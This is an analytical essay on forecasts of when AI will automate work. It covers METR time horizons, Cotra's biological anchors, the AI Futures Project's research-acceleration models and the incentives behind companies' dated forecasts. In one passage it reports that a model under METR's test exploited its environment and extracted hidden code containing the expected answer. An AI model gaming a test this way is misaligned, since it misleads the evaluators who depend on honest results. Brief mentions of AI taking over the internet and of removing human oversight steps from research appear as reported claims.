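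Reliability matters more than the table suggests. If we keep the assumption about the 80% time horizon and extend the curve to 99% success, a model with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours can manage only tasks of about five minutes. Reaching a year of work at 99% would take nearly eight more doublings than at 50%, which at four months each moves the date from July 2028 to early 2031. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. In response to concerns about reliability, it says that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates and that it expects the same at higher levels. That is reasonable, but similar growth rates would not remove the delay, which comes from the lower starting point at 99%. Whether a user needs 99% reliability depends on how easily she can check the result and try again.

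The 2,000-hour threshold, about one working year, is an easily remembered convention. No data show how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can automate a job, let alone all jobs. An AI that can complete any one-year project can perhaps do most careers as a series of projects. But a manager's tenth year at a firm depends on what she learned in the first nine.

### How much the trend can bear

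The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this uncertainty alone can move a date by more than a year. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR with little evidence of where its abilities end. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January version.

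Cheating has also made test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test environment. In one run, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The trend itself is also open to some doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models made the easier increase in 2023 and 2024, so a doubling time that includes those years may be too short. Beyond 30 minutes,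 where the fast growth of 2025 and early 2026 took place, Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, gives a different reason to expect slower growth. It attributes the recent pace to companies' rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing, spending on it can only grow as fast as the total. The post forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027.

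METR's newest results, from November 2026, don't settle whether that has begun. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities still grow exponentially. But the models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

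The calculation with seven doublings treats all work as if it resembled METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that hardly any of these tasks carry a penalty for mistakes and that none involve other agents. He also criticises the small sample of human testers, drawn from METR's own peers. METR concedes much of this. Its testers know as little about a project as a new hire does, so they take longer than an experienced employee would, which makes the time horizon look longer. METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, such as self-driving, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the time horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter, that work needs 6.6 extra doublings, which at four months each adds more than two years.

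Data from inside an AI company show how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of the company's research tasks that agents complete unaided. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we assign each group a task length in the middle of its range and fit the type of curve METR uses to the two points, the 50% time horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. But it starts so much lower that, at that rate, it reaches a year of work only in late 2030, more than two years after the corresponding date in the table.

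This is a crude estimate from two points a month, and OpenAI's agents may fail more often partly because researchers give them harder work as they improve. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. By contrast, for software that a machine can check easily and that needs few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026. AI can therefore already do a year of work on some kinds of task but only an afternoon's work on others.

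The sum leaves out physical work and cost, although full automation of labor (FAOL) requires machines to be cheaper than people. METR has tried to measure cost separately. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent achieves more for the money than a person does. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. On larger budgets, people still achieved more for the money, at least in this one rather heavily optimised contest.

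### Comparing computers with brains

Before anybody had measured time horizons, the most detailed dated forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Her calculation starts from the brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that an equally capable AI system would need about ten times as many, because engineers would design it less efficiently than evolution had designed the brain. The next step is to estimate how much computing it takes to train such a system. A person of about thirty has lived for 10^9 seconds, so if training resembles a childhood and a youth, it needs

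10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

If training has to repeat the work of evolution, it needs as much computing as all our ancestors' brains did, which Cotra put at about 10^41 operations. She made four more estimates in between, three based on how training needs grow with the size of a neural network and one on the amount of information in the human genome. She then weighted the six estimates and combined them.

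Cotra's last step was to estimate when someone could afford the computing required. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it approached a fixed share of the economy. These assumptions gave a median date of about 2050.

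A post-mortem in 2026 found most of these inputs roughly right and attributed the result to one of them, algorithmic progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months. A simplified calculation, which ignores the limit on spending, shows how much this matters. With Cotra's assumptions, affordable computing, counting better algorithms, doubles 1.3 times a year (0.4 from prices, 0.5 from spending and 0.4 from algorithms), or 39 times between 2020 and 2050. If algorithms instead contribute 1.5 doublings a year, as Epoch's estimate implies, the total is 2.4 a year and the same 39 doublings take about 16 years, which moves the date from 2050 to 2036.

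When Cotra wrote, there was only one proper study of algorithmic progress, and it concerned image recognition. She rounded its estimate towards slower progress, but her date would have been far too late even if she had rounded the other way. Some readers of the post-mortem suspected that she had settled on a respectable-sounding date in advance because of social pressure, and would have adjusted other inputs if this one had been higher. Her 2022 revision lends them some support, since she moved her median to 2040 mostly because of further thinking and discussion rather than events, and changed several inputs to get there. However, her other inputs have held up well, which would be surprising if she had bent them to fit. The record therefore shows little sign of tampering, but it confirms that the method left her a good deal of discretion.

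Most of that room came from the weights. The lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, or 56 doublings, which at 1.3 a year is 43 years. No experiment could have told Cotra in 2020 whether training an AI system is more like raising a child or more like evolving a species. (Training runs have since passed 10^24 operations without a second Industrial Revolution, so the lowest anchor at least was too low.)

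### AI that speeds up AI research

Both methods so far project a fairly steady trend. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects the trend to steepen because AI systems will do more and more of the research that improves them. Its model gives dates for a series of milestones.

An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. The group used to date this milestone from METR's time horizons. But as the AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026, it's unclear which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extends the growth of uplift minus 1:

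T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which the milestone arrives, d the doubling time and T the wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. These estimates give log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, so T is 21 months and the milestone arrives in about May 2028.

Estimates of today's uplift differ enormously, although it sounds like the easiest of the three numbers to measure. A METR study of programmers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an April 2026 survey. The formula gives September 2027 if today's uplift is 4 instead of 2, and spring 2030 if it is 1.04. The uplift of 20 at the finishing line is a guess, because no company at that stage exists yet.

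The AI Futures Project also used two other methods to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on time horizons and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar results, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is a weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

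After the Automated Coder, progress depends on what the group calls research taste, the skill of picking experiments worth running. Better taste yields better algorithms, which yield AI systems with still better taste. The speed of this loop also depends on the available computing power and, since the August version, on the time it takes to train a new system before a better algorithm pays off. The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which outperforms the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore do all white-collar work. Neither milestone includes physical work.

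The group's dates moved much earlier in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little, and in it he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all considered it likely that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a considerable assumption because the same authors urge companies to slow it.

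The main cause was a study that METR published five days earlier. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause and thought that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not have sustained it.

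If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, its own contribution is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. They therefore discarded all simulations that didn't match this speedup, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, for instance of the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

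A forecast should change after such a surprise, but the size of this change is open to question. A model that gave the truth a chance of under 4% may have the wrong structure, and if so, the few simulations that happened to match are a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They found that the date became later again when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

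METR's estimate is also uncertain. At the low end of its range, the contribution of AI would be only 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2, about what some forecasters had expected for 2026. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that this evidence often allowed several interpretations. Several of the simpler extrapolations also use Anthropic's data, so their agreement with METR's study is weaker evidence than it looks.

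Each modeller openly applies a personal correction to the model's output. Eli Lifland moves the date of the Automated Coder later to allow for mistakes that nobody has found yet. In August Brendan Halstead cut the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because the higher figure felt too confident. Another correction is harder to trace to a specific reason. One author tried to explain why Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder sooner than he did, and said in an answer published by the AI Futures Project that the biggest difference was probably "a pure vibes-level difference".

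### Bottlenecks

The usual objection to this kind of model is that research can go only as fast as its slowest part. Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers, gives the total speed-up when AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and people do the rest at their old pace:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast, and making the AI even faster can't push that past ten. People would still have to choose directions and approve large experiments, and the experiments would take time on scarce chips.

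*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses the same law to predict that competition will push companies to keep automating, because each further step adds more to the maximum speedup than the last. Raising the automated share from 90% to 95%, for example, raises the maximum from tenfold to twentyfold. The paper reports that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and that AI companies expect to hand over the whole process in 2027 or 2028 (OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028).

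This reply gives a reason for companies to want to remove the last human steps, but doesn't show whether AI will be good enough to take them over. In METR's November tests, AI did badly at the sort of judgement those steps require. However, Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. The AI Futures Project's model includes limits on computing power. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead sets a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI to allow for steps that can't run in parallel, though the number of such steps is again a guess.

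### From research to the economy

A forecast of full automation also has to explain how automation spreads from AI companies to the rest of the economy. Epoch AI published a model of this in 2025 called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In GATE, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let AI do a growing share of the tasks in the economy. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

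How fast output grows depends on how well one task can stand in for another. Suppose that half of all tasks are automated and half need people, and that output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where A is the amount of automated work, B the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Now let A rise to 100. If ρ is close to zero, so that the two kinds of work replace each other moderately well, output grows tenfold. If ρ is −1, so that each is of little use without the other, output only doubles. Should the workers whose tasks AI has taken over move to the remaining ones and double B, output roughly quadruples. Only when machines can do the other half too does it grow a hundredfold. A small remainder of human work can thus hold back growth for a long time, and it also keeps people employed at good wages while it lasts.

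GATE's users have to decide how much computing full automation requires, much the same quantity that Cotra tried to estimate from brains and evolution. The model uses this guess to calculate a path for growth, wages and investment, but the guess remains just as uncertain. GATE also assumes an investor who looks far ahead and spends whatever is best for the long run. At the model's standard settings, this investor puts far more into AI from the start than real companies did in 2025. Epoch AI offers GATE as a tool for comparing scenarios. These assumptions do little harm in such comparisons, but they do more harm if someone quotes a date from one of the model's runs as a forecast.

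Economists tend to object that adoption will be slow. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that even a record like Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over their work. GATE includes adjustment costs that slow the change, but a hospital's fear of a lawsuit is hard to express as such a cost. The AI Futures Project can answer that TED-AI is a claim about feasibility, and that the loop needs only AI companies to adopt AI, which they do faster than anyone. Lifland also expects automation in chip-making and the wider economy to speed up the later milestones. The group's answer protects its forecast for 2027, but leaves the forecast without a date for adoption outside the AI companies.

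## What companies and investors gain from a date

Like the modellers, the head of an AI company has wide discretion over the date they forecast, but the company also earns money if people believe it. A stake is the money, influence or reputation that a forecaster or funder stands to gain or lose from people believing a forecast. It is a reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't refute it, because people who sincerely expect automation soon are the most likely to start a company that works on it. To check a forecast, we need to know which way the stake could bias it, and AI companies have incentives to bias their forecasts in several directions at once.

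### How a date becomes money

Investors pay now for profits that arrive later, so the date directly affects what a share is worth. Suppose that a company will earn a yearly profit Π once machines can do most office work, T years from now, and nothing before that. At a yearly discount rate r, the company is worth

V = (Π / r) / (1 + r)^T.

With an annual profit of $300 billion and a discount rate of 10%, the company is worth $2.05 trillion if the machines are four years away and $0.79 trillion if they are fourteen years away. A ten-year delay removes more than three fifths of the value, although the technology and its eventual profits stay the same.

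This example may be made up, but investors do pay such sums. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq on the 19th. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Buyers at the offer price therefore paid about 22 times yearly revenue, mostly for growth that hasn't happened yet.

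A company must file a registration statement, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it lists in the United States. Companies often use it to show investors how large their market could become. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* compares several such figures. In 2020 Airbnb claimed a market of $3.4 trillion, based on what people spend on stays and experiences. SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, claimed $28.5 trillion, most of it from AI. Anthropic wrote that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion last year, and its own current revenue is about 0.17% of that. The $40 trillion is the value of human work, so it describes a market for AI only if AI can take part in most of that work before investors lose patience.

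Even a company that automated all this work couldn't collect $40 trillion. Employers switch to machines to save money, so they will pay less for the machines than they paid for the people. If AI did the work at a tenth of the cost, revenue would be $4 trillion, and competition between AI companies could reduce it further.

An early date also justifies spending on data centres. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. One set of agreements, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of what Anthropic took in per month over the summer. A chief executive who had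 signed such contracts and then announced that useful automation was twenty years off would have some explaining to do. The contracts are also some evidence of sincerity, because it would be reckless to commit that much money to a date one thinks is false. (Though a company may also sign out of fear that its rivals will get the chips.)

A near date encourages customers to buy sooner if they believe it. A law firm has more reason to buy a system now and train its staff on it if it expects AI to draft its contracts unaided within 18 months than if it expects this in 2045. Business customers also matter more to AI companies than they used to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses now bring in most of the company's revenue, up from around 30% (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*). But a near date can also make a customer hesitate,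 since a firm that expects a far better system next year may not want to sign a five-year contract for the current one.

Staff have similar reasons to care about the date. AI companies pay people partly in shares, and a recruit who expects full automation by 2030 will value those shares more highly than one who expects it in 2060. She may also want to work where she expects the decisive developments to happen, whatever the pay.

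A near date strengthens the case for governments to act now. In an essay on policy, Amodei writes that if AI's scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", the result will probably be what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He contrasts this with the several years Congress can take to pass a law. If he expected such AI in 2050, Congress could wait until 2040 to start. The argument may well be right, but it depends on the early date, and it makes legislators want to consult the person who supplies that date.

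### Reasons to say less

Public anger gives companies a reason to avoid dated forecasts. Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that one is a serious accident at any AI company, which could lead to "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic also warns that opponents of data centres have become better organised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. It lists taxes aimed at AI as a risk too. Opponents of data centres and supporters of such taxes can quote a forecast that machines will soon take most office jobs.

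A dated forecast can also unsettle customers. A bank will find it harder to get its clerks to adopt a new system if the maker has told newspapers that the clerks will be gone in two years. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic counts Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

A company that has publicly predicted a harm will also find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause and that its insurance may not cover the damage, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

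Many of these pressures concern who will lose a job, which is what voters and employees want to know. Investors and customers want to know when machines will be able to do the work. A company can satisfy both groups by giving an early date for this and saying little about jobs.

Anthropic predicts in its S-1 that AI which exceeds top human experts, and can use a computer as a remote worker does, will "become widely available within a few years", as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*. But it describes the near-term opportunity in $40 trillion of knowledge work as making the workers "meaningfully more productive". It says that AI may disrupt the economy as earlier technologies did, "but greater in magnitude". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company,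 and that it plays down the danger considerably. That is one blogger's judgement, and the S-1 mentions existential risk to humanity, so it is not obviously meant to reassure. But Anthropic is more specific about the market than about what happens to the people who now do the work.

### Mechanize

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, the institute behind the GATE model, announced a start-up that would build simulated workplaces in which AI systems could practise jobs. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that its purpose was to enable "the full automation of the economy". They called the potential market "absurdly large" because workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. The investors they named were Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison, Dwarkesh Patel, Sholto Douglas and Marcus Abramovitch.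 Collison co-founded the payments company Stripe, Patel hosts a podcast on which heads of AI companies appear, and Douglas is a researcher at Anthropic.

*AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, which draws on a New York Times interview, reports that the founders think full automation could take 10 to 30 years. Counted from 2025, that is between 2035 and 2055, which is later than we might expect from people with this pitch. The account is second-hand and doesn't give the founders' exact definition of full automation, but the range agrees with what they had said elsewhere.

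Erdil has the clearest record of dated forecasts. In a written debate in November 2023, he gave a median estimate of 40 years, or about 2063, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Ajeya Cotra said 13 years and Daniel Kokotajlo said 4. On Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil gave a date of around 2045 for AI that can do everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu, on the same episode, gave a date about five years earlier. Listeners would have benefited from knowing that Patel had invested in Mechanize, though an investor would have gained little from the episode title he chose, which put AGI 30 years away.

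In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu publicly offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, with the outcome depending partly on AI's scores on named benchmarks. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, because models had improved faster than they had expected.

Erdil's date moved about 18 years earlier between late 2023 and the founding, and more if we allow for the stricter definition in 2025. He may have been planning the company for part of that time, but AI also improved a lot in those 17 months, and other forecasters moved their dates earlier too. The range reported after the founding, 10 to 30 years, still includes his date of 2045 and Besiroglu's of about 2040. Nothing in this record suggests that the founders moved their dates earlier after they started the company.

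Mechanize's founders may not even benefit from a very early date. The company sells training environments to companies whose models fall short. In the announcement, the founders write that current models are unreliable, handle long contexts badly and can't carry out long plans "without going off the rails". If AI companies were going to fix all this by 2027 without help, Mechanize would have little to offer them. A date twenty years away gives it time to build a long and profitable business. The delay hardly weakens the pitch, because a start-up needs only a very small share of such a large market. At a discount rate of 10%, a yearly market of $60 trillion is worth $23 trillion a year today if it arrives in ten years and $3.4 trillion if it arrives in thirty.

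Critics objected to the founders' change of sides more than to their dates. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the start-up as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been feeding into work on stronger AI systems. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at the institute for about a month after the announcement, which meant working for a supposedly neutral observer of AI progress and a company that wanted to speed it up at the same time.

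Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, replied that the institute's staff hold a variety of views and that he tries to make its work useful to people whatever they believe. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, which relied heavily on Epoch AI's data although he disagrees with its outlook. He also said he had become more sceptical about the risks of AI as he learned more. This is a fair answer to the charge of betrayal, since nobody has to keep the opinions that donors or readers assumed he had, but it is weaker against the charge of conflict of interest. A researcher who is about to found an AI company has reasons to choose some questions over others, and his colleagues can't correct for that if they don't know his plans. But the conflict would discredit Epoch AI's findings only if it had changed them, and outsiders can check much of that work because the institute publishes its data and methods.

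Besiroglu's reply on wages was less convincing. He told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable "in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", but there will be no such roles if Mechanize succeeds in automating everything. His second argument, that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare payments, is consistent with the company's purpose, but those sources of income wouldn't help someone who owns nothing and whose government is short of money.

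### Dates that are targets

Some dates are targets that an organisation sets for its own work. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added that the company might totally fail.

Readers can't infer from a target how likely the event is. A manager may set a date that her team has a 90% chance of meeting, or one that it has a 20% chance of meeting because she thinks people work harder that way. If OpenAI misses its March 2028 target, it will have missed a goal but won't have made a false prediction. Setting a target can also change the outcome, since the company can move researchers and chips to the work needed to meet it. Unless an outsider is involved, the company that sets the target also decides what counts as meeting it.

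OpenAI declared the intern achieved on 6 September 2026, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Whether OpenAI met the target depends largely on how much direction is allowed. By its own estimate, its agents still couldn't complete most four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided in October, and those are much shorter than a few days, so it missed the target if an intern has to work alone. But real interns get a good deal of direction, and OpenAI never promised a system that needs none. When Altman announced the target, he gave no list of tasks or success rate that could settle the matter.

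The declaration is still some evidence that OpenAI can plan a year ahead, but it is poor evidence about 2028, because an automated researcher has to work without most of the supervision that made the intern possible. Journalists who report that "OpenAI expects" an automated researcher in March 2028 have turned the target into a forecast, probably a more confident one than Altman would endorse.

### When a definition was worth billions

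For several years, large payments depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is close to full automation. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

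This gave the two partners opposite interests in the date. Microsoft would lose its access to the most valuable systems if OpenAI declared AGI early, so it needed a definition that was hard to meet. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. A machine could meet the charter's definition of AGI and still fail this test, for instance if competition kept prices low. Two months after the report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism was reasonable, though he also had a strong financial reason to make it.

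OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the terms of their agreement in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, but OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. Press reports put that share at 20%. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, confirmation one year earlier would have saved it $10 billion.

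In April 2026 the companies also stopped tying OpenAI's payments to its technical progress. The payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total. Neither company now has much to gain from claiming or denying that AGI has arrived, at least under this part of the agreement. Comparing OpenAI's or Microsoft's statements about AGI over the years therefore requires knowing which terms applied at the time, because before October 2025 an announcement that AGI had arrived could have started a contract dispute.

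### The softer message of 2026

In May and June 2026 several company heads became more cautious about predicting job losses. Mousicos reports that Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". Amodei softened his forecast about such jobs in the same month, and Suleyman restated his in June.

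Many people suspect that planned share listings explain the change. The timing fits Anthropic, which announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. A company about to sell shares to millions of people has good reason not to frighten them or their representatives in Congress. It also has a legal reason to be careful, because US law restricts publicity that could stir up interest in shares before the sale. Anthropic made its 1 June announcement under a rule that allows only the most basic facts about a planned offering.

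The explanation fits the other two men less well. Microsoft has been a listed company since 1986, so Suleyman had no listing to prepare. OpenAI did plan to list, but *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and called the moment "ill-advised" because of AI safety concerns. Brockman has since said that the company could be ready in 2027, and in November Altman confirmed that it still intends to list eventually, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI therefore had an interest in investors' goodwill in May, but a less pressing one than Anthropic's.

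Amodei's later statements also fit the theory poorly. In September, with the listing two months away, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Someone trying to calm investors would not have said this. The theory could still be right if the listing made him careful only about jobs, but then we would have to explain why investors would worry more about unemployment than about AI taking over the internet.

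Altman offered a simpler explanation, that fewer jobs had disappeared than he had expected. Forecasters should revise their views when the evidence goes against them, and this evidence would explain why people at companies with very different finances changed their message at about the same time. It doesn't explain everything, since evidence about present jobs is a poor guide to whether machines will be able to do the work in 2028, and some studies did find that AI was affecting entry-level work.

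Fear of a public backlash would also have affected all three companies at once, because they all need permits for data centres and the United States had a national election due in November. Customers may have played a part too, because a tool that helps employees is easier to sell to a nervous workforce than one that replaces them. These explanations can all be true. Judging by the timing alone, the listing may explain some of what Anthropic did, while disappointing job-loss figures and public opinion better explain why Microsoft and OpenAI did much the same.

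The interest in a high share price continues after the first day of trading. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year, so they will also gain from a high price in November 2027. Outside shareholders can't order the founders to change their message, because the founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote. But outside shareholders who dislike the message can sell their shares, which would lower the price.

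### What securities law does to a forecast

US law treats the same forecast differently depending on who makes it and when. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a safe harbour, or protection from private lawsuits, for forward-looking statements. Investors can't win damages over a wrong forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without adequate warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false when he made it. A Microsoft shareholder suing over Suleyman's 18-month forecast would need evidence that he didn't believe it, such as an email admitting this.

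The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so it didn't apply to Anthropic's forecasts before the listing and doesn't apply to OpenAI's today. If the S-1 contains a false statement of an important fact, buyers of the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

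Forecasts in an S-1 still have some legal protection. An older SEC rule covers them if the company had a reasonable basis and made them in good faith. Courts also consider the warnings that accompany a forecast, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission makes the opinion misleading. These protections give companies a reason to write "we believe", keep the date loose and list everything that could go wrong. "Within a few years" is easier to defend than "by the end of 2028". Anthropic also told investors not to expect its revenue to keep growing at comparable rates.

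The State of AI, a little-known website, points out that this style is difficult for a company whose own researchers fear catastrophe. If Anthropic described the risk as its staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use the filing against it. If it played the risk down, one of its own research leads would be on record contradicting the filing. The law thus discourages both alarming and reassuring statements, if somebody can show that they differ from what the company knows.

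The SEC isn't bound by the safe harbour and can act against any company that deceives investors, listed or not. Its best-known cases about AI concern claims about the present. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. He had raised over $42 million and told investors that AI completed the app's purchases. According to the charges, contract workers completed them by hand.

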